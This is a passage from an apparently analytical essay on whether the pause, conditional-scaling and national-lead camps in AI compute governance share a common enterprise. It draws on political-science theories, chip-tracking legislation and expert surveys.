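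The need for different designs matters more if working together requires common interests. Engineers can use much the same skills to build a register of exported chips or of all chips. But the camps want different laws once a law has to specify whose chips it covers. The arms controllers agreed about missile defences, the decision their government faced. The compute camps can likewise agree on tracking exports, but not on the next decision, whether to track chips domestically.

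Haas's withdrawal test is a way to judge whether support would lapse, based on how people would respond to evidence against their causal beliefs. The table gives likely responses to three hypothetical findings.

| Finding | Pause | Conditional scaling | National lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers are enough to train dangerous AI | Chip controls lose most of their value | Compute triggers lose most of their value | A lead in chips loses some of its value |
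| Developers can reliably make any model safe | No more reason to halt | Check only that developers use the method | Keep denying chips if the aim is power |
| China can make all the chips it wants | Inspect Chinese factories as well | Little change | Export controls lose most of their value |

Only the finding about compute itself would weaken all three cases. Each of the other two findings would divide the camps differently, as one would expect if they share only one causal belief. These differences need not stop them from cooperating in the meantime, since scientists who wanted disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure.

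The specialists share an enterprise if common practices are what define one. If common interests define it instead, the camps share a separate enterprise for each bill they all want, and it lasts as long as they all want that bill.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described cooperation of this kind, without requiring a community, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges who hold different theories of free speech can agree that a particular speaker broke no law, and settle the case while saying little about the theory. Such agreements are useful when a decision cannot wait for the underlying dispute to be resolved. In AI policy, they could help people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about future catastrophes support the same rules, for example on military AI or disinformation.

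Much of the compute case fits this description. Nobody will soon settle how hard it is to make AI safe, and smugglers are moving chips now. An agreement of this kind can also be so vague that it changes nothing, as many statements of AI ethics have been. The Chip Security Act avoids this because it sets deadlines and makes a particular department responsible.

Agreeing on a chip register settles less than agreeing on a court ruling. A ruling ends the case, so judges who supported it for different reasons need not argue over them again. A register leads to further decisions about who may read it, whose chips it covers and what happens to an operator who breaks the rules, and each of these reopens the dispute among its supporters. If they have avoided discussing their reasons, they may not know in advance which decision will divide them, and they may have given up a conversation that could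 have changed someone's mind.

If Sunstein is right, the camps will agree on individual measures and disagree about any general statement of purpose. A 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act opened with the goal of making American technology the foundation of AI worldwide. A supporter of a pause could hardly endorse that goal but could still want the bill's chip tracking.

The philosopher John Rawls described a stronger kind of agreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook, so they keep to the principles even if they become powerful enough to impose something else. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, which resembles a treaty between rival states that each side keeps only while this serves its interests.

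Suppose a government committed to a national lead gained full control of the register. It would still let foreign inspectors check American data centres if the agreement were an overlapping consensus on mutual openness, but it would keep the entries secret if the agreement were a *modus vivendi*. The reasons people give for seeking a national lead favour secrecy, so *modus vivendi* is the better description.

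The principle that nobody should train an extremely dangerous model in secret might attract a true overlapping consensus. But it would rule out a classified American project, which people who want a national lead for the sake of power might well favour.

### One object with several uses

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer showed how people can work together without agreeing on a purpose. Their 1989 article, *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects*, is about the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, trappers wanted money, and university administrators wanted prestige. All of them could use the same specimens, maps and field notes. Star and Griesemer called these boundary objects, meaning things that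 each group can adapt to its own use while they remain recognisably the same across groups.

A chip register is like the museum's collection, from which each visitor takes what they need. A report of training compute is like the standard forms on which collectors recorded where and when they caught an animal. A developer can fill in the same form whether the reader wants to enforce a compute ceiling or decide which models to test. The theory predicts that cooperation will last as long as the forms stay standard and no group needs to redesign the object for its own use.

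The comparison fails when using an instrument for one purpose makes it less useful for another. Paying a trapper did not make the specimen less useful to Grinnell. But if the United States uses a register to deny China chips, China has less reason to register its own, and the register becomes less useful for verifying a pause. Chips with built-in licences have the same problem once somebody has to hold the keys.

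### Coalitions and mixed motives

The political scientist Paul Sabatier's concept of advocacy coalitions, which he described in 1988, includes the senators and campaigners that Haas's concept leaves out. These coalitions are made up of officials, politicians, lobbyists, journalists and researchers who share basic beliefs and coordinate their activity, typically for a decade or more. Sabatier sorted their beliefs by how readily people change them. Fundamental values hardly change. Beliefs about the policy field, such as how serious a problem is and whose welfare matters most, change rarely. Views on details, such as budgets and numerical limits, change much more easily, so members will compromise on those first.

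Sabatier's framework suggests that the camps are three coalitions that sometimes want the same bill. Members of a coalition are supposed to share fundamental beliefs, and the camps disagree about whether AI development should continue and for whose benefit. The chip campaign does resemble a single coalition in other ways. Its membership is mixed, the joint letter on the GAIN AI Act is the sort of coordination Sabatier had in mind, and an argument over whether a trigger should be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would be an ordinary dispute about details.

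The alliance's record is also too short to judge, because most of it dates from 2025. If the alliance survived a fight over domestic tracking and still existed in 2035, it would count as a single coalition under Sabatier's framework.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes two groups with different interests in banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. Yandle's theory predicts that laws will take a form that suits the people who profit.

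Some supporters of chip controls, including Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and firms that sell verification services, stand to gain commercially from them. But most of the disagreement among the three camps is about danger and power. Nvidia also had a great deal of money at stake, and it opposed the GAIN AI Act.

The roles are also partly reversed, because Yandle's Baptists supplied the moral argument, while the safety groups' public case focused on smuggling, scarce chips and competition with China. None of the four bills would limit American training runs. American AI companies would probably prefer to avoid such limits, but so would anyone who sincerely wanted a national lead, so the absence of limits does not show whether profit shaped the bills.

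### Building the capacity before deciding its use

A narrower claim avoids some of these problems. The camps might have a common enterprise in building the capacity to track chips and verify their use, but not in deciding what to do with it. John Ikenberry's study of postwar economic planning, in Haas's special issue, offers some support. Haas concluded from it that experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl".

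Some technical work is already not tied to one strategy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes the same chip features for enforcing regulation, backing up company policies and preventing the spread of hazardous AI. It adds that location checks could eventually support agreements restricting advanced chips to "actors that adhere to responsible AI development standards". Such agreements would deny chips based on conduct instead of nationality, which would suit conditional scaling better than the present export controls do.

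Agreement on tools is easier to reach internationally as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises points on which AI researchers around the world agree. But it warns in its conclusion that developing better tools for managing risk does little by itself to spread good practice, share benefits fairly or check the power of those who hold the tools.

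The order in which people build the tools also favours one camp. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the main treaty mechanisms, such as secure meters on chips, need another 18 months to 4 years of research. Deploying them widely enough would take about 4 more years. It also estimates that governments have roughly as long to require such features before chipmaking spreads beyond a few companies.

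Location checks for exported chips are much closer to being ready than the features a pause would need. A programme that built whatever was available would therefore support a national-lead strategy years before it could support a pause, and the features for a pause might arrive too late.

Supporters of a pause could bargain over the order in which capacity is built. They might back export tracking on condition that Congress also paid for research on secure meters, or that chipmakers used designs that would later let several governments share the keys. If supporters of a national lead accepted such terms, even though they had to give something up and gained little, that would be good evidence that the camps were building capacity together. If they refused, it would mean the camps had only wanted the same first product.

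### A smaller community of specialists

The other narrow claim is that specialists in compute governance form a small epistemic community, and that all three camps draw on its work. These specialists clearly share methods and many causal beliefs, but it is less clear that they share values. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* had co-authors who differed over which proposals were desirable. In Haas's grid, people who have agreed knowledge but no shared principled beliefs are a discipline or profession, not an epistemic community.

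A defender of the claim could say that the specialists share a more modest value: governments should be able to see and check the largest AI projects. That is enough to recommend a register, but not to determine who should read it. Haas also allows for intense debate within a community when new information leads members to refine their ideas and reach a new consensus. A dispute about how small a data centre satellites can detect fits that description, but a dispute about whether to trust Beijing does not, because more satellite images will not settle it.

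The distinction affects how much authority the specialists have. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), a study of space debris, cites Haas's point that experts lose authority if their policy advice does not follow strictly from their knowledge. An engineer can say from expertise that a ping can show that a chip is not in Shenzhen, but saying that China should not have H200s also requires political judgement.

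*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Haas's concept to AI researchers more widely. It used Cross's conditions for influence, which include an uncertain and prominent issue, access to decision-makers, an early or technical stage of policymaking, and more credibility and cohesion than rival groups. It concluded that the AI community largely met these conditions, but noted doubts about whether experts on military AI were coherent enough to repeat the arms controllers' success. The timing condition has since become harder for compute specialists to meet, because chip policy is much less technical than it was in 2020 and is now handled by presidents and through the annual defence bill.

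Whaling shows what might happen to a group in this position. Peterson's study, *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (1992), found that whale scientists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Before then the industry's managers had more influence, and afterwards the environmentalists did. The scientists still narrowed the choices by helping to prevent the heaviest hunting in the 1940s and 1950s, and later the strictest forms of protection.

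The conflict over purpose eventually overwhelmed them. According to *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), better scientific advice helped turn the commission from a "whaling club" towards conservation, and the environmental movement then made it a protectionist body amid strong political polarisation. Bailey (2008) argues that the resulting ban on commercial whaling never became a settled international norm, partly because no epistemic community emerged to support it.

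Compute specialists could have limited but useful influence. They can tell supporters of a pause the lowest compute cap that inspectors could verify, and tell supporters of a national lead what chip tracking would miss. They are less likely to determine whether governments halt AI development, allow it to scale under conditions, or deny chips to rivals.

### What evidence would count

| Evidence | For a common enterprise in capacity | For a community of specialists |
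|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Agreement on building tools and disagreement on using them | Specialists agree with one another more than with their own camps |
| Co-authorship | Joint papers by people from all three camps | A close group of authors whom all three camps cite |
| Funding | Backers with different aims pay for the same tools | Support for the field that does not depend on one aim |
| Conduct when aims conflict | Camps pay for tools that mainly help another camp | Specialists give every camp the same advice and withdraw it if the evidence changes |

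No published survey appears to sort experts by the three strategies, but some cover related questions. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest, at 1.56. The statement that thresholds should be enforceable scored 1.46.

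The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute and whether capability thresholds should determine if development pauses. Experts outside the private sector tended to favour using compute to identify systems for closer scrutiny, averaging 0.79. Those in companies leaned slightly against it, averaging −0.17, though only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector.

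This pattern gives some support to the idea of a common enterprise in capacity, because the experts agreed more about being able to check a rule than about what the rule should measure. It counts against the claim that experts in general see compute as the place to act. However, the survey covered many kinds of AI policy experts, and compute specialists might agree much more closely. An earlier survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, *New Survey*, similarly found overwhelming support among 51 experts for outside audits and for testing models before release. Experts can agree on such practices more easily when they don't have to say what should follow from a bad result.

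People who work on national security disagree more than the idea of a national-lead camp suggests. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of these, 38% favoured an even balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. While 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, only 44% thought international coordination would be effective against catastrophic risks, compared with about three-quarters for testing and evaluation. Many of these practitioners might therefore accept safety conditions but doubt that a treaty could enforce a pause.

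The survey is also an example of joint work. The Institute for Security and Technology, a national-security think tank, carried it out with support from the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023. A retired Air Force general co-wrote the foreword. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute used the launch to urge detailed talks with China.

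An organisation can also work on more than one strategy at the same time. The publications list printed with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* includes the study of chip smuggling it produced with the Center for a New American Security, which defends the American lead. The list in the institute's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* includes both Avellar's guide to verifying chip exports and a proposal for a US–China dialogue on AI incidents. The institute's researchers may, however, see both denial and cooperation as serving American security.

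Co-authorship could provide more systematic evidence. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped 6,442 conference papers to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. About 83% of collaborations were within one group, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one group rose to about 91%.

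Nobody appears to have made a similar map of compute governance, and the method would need changes. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers largely by keywords, but a paper on a treaty and a paper on export controls may both often use words like "verification" and "threshold". Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, but much of the work on compute is published as preprints and think-tank reports.

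A few names recur across the strategies. Koopmanschap helped write the Compute Pause Button proposal, then worked with Barten on a comparison of verification plans. Barten had earlier helped Scholefield and colleagues draft a conditional treaty. Lennart Heim worked on the general case for governing compute, on thresholds for regulation and on customer checks for cloud providers. Some citations also span the strategies. Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a pause cites a paper on AI and national security strategy, a Commerce Department notice about export controls and a study of cloud companies as regulators' intermediaries. These examples are consistent with a small specialist community, but they are too few and selective to show how close-knit the field is.

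Close ties could also make agreement look broader than it is. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who concluded that AI safety researchers had formed an epistemic community, rooted partly in the effective altruism movement. Ahmed and colleagues described close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation, and warned of a monoculture. If compute specialists largely share the same networks and funders, their agreement is weaker evidence that independent experts would agree.

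Cooperation across borders would be a stronger sign. Haas thought that if experts in different countries worked towards a common policy with no material interests binding them, this would strongly suggest a transnational epistemic community. American and Chinese engineers who jointly designed a chip register would fit that description. So far, the clearest Chinese contribution to the debate is criticism, such as Yao and Li's complaint that American disclosure rules are one-way.

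The strongest evidence would be how supporters of the three strategies act when their aims conflict, but there is very little of it. Some safety campaigners backed the GAIN AI Act even though it would have sent more chips to American laboratories. That could mean they valued the alliance, or that they wanted an American lead themselves. Foster's planned bill on operating licences may provide better evidence in 2027, because it will have to specify who issues them.
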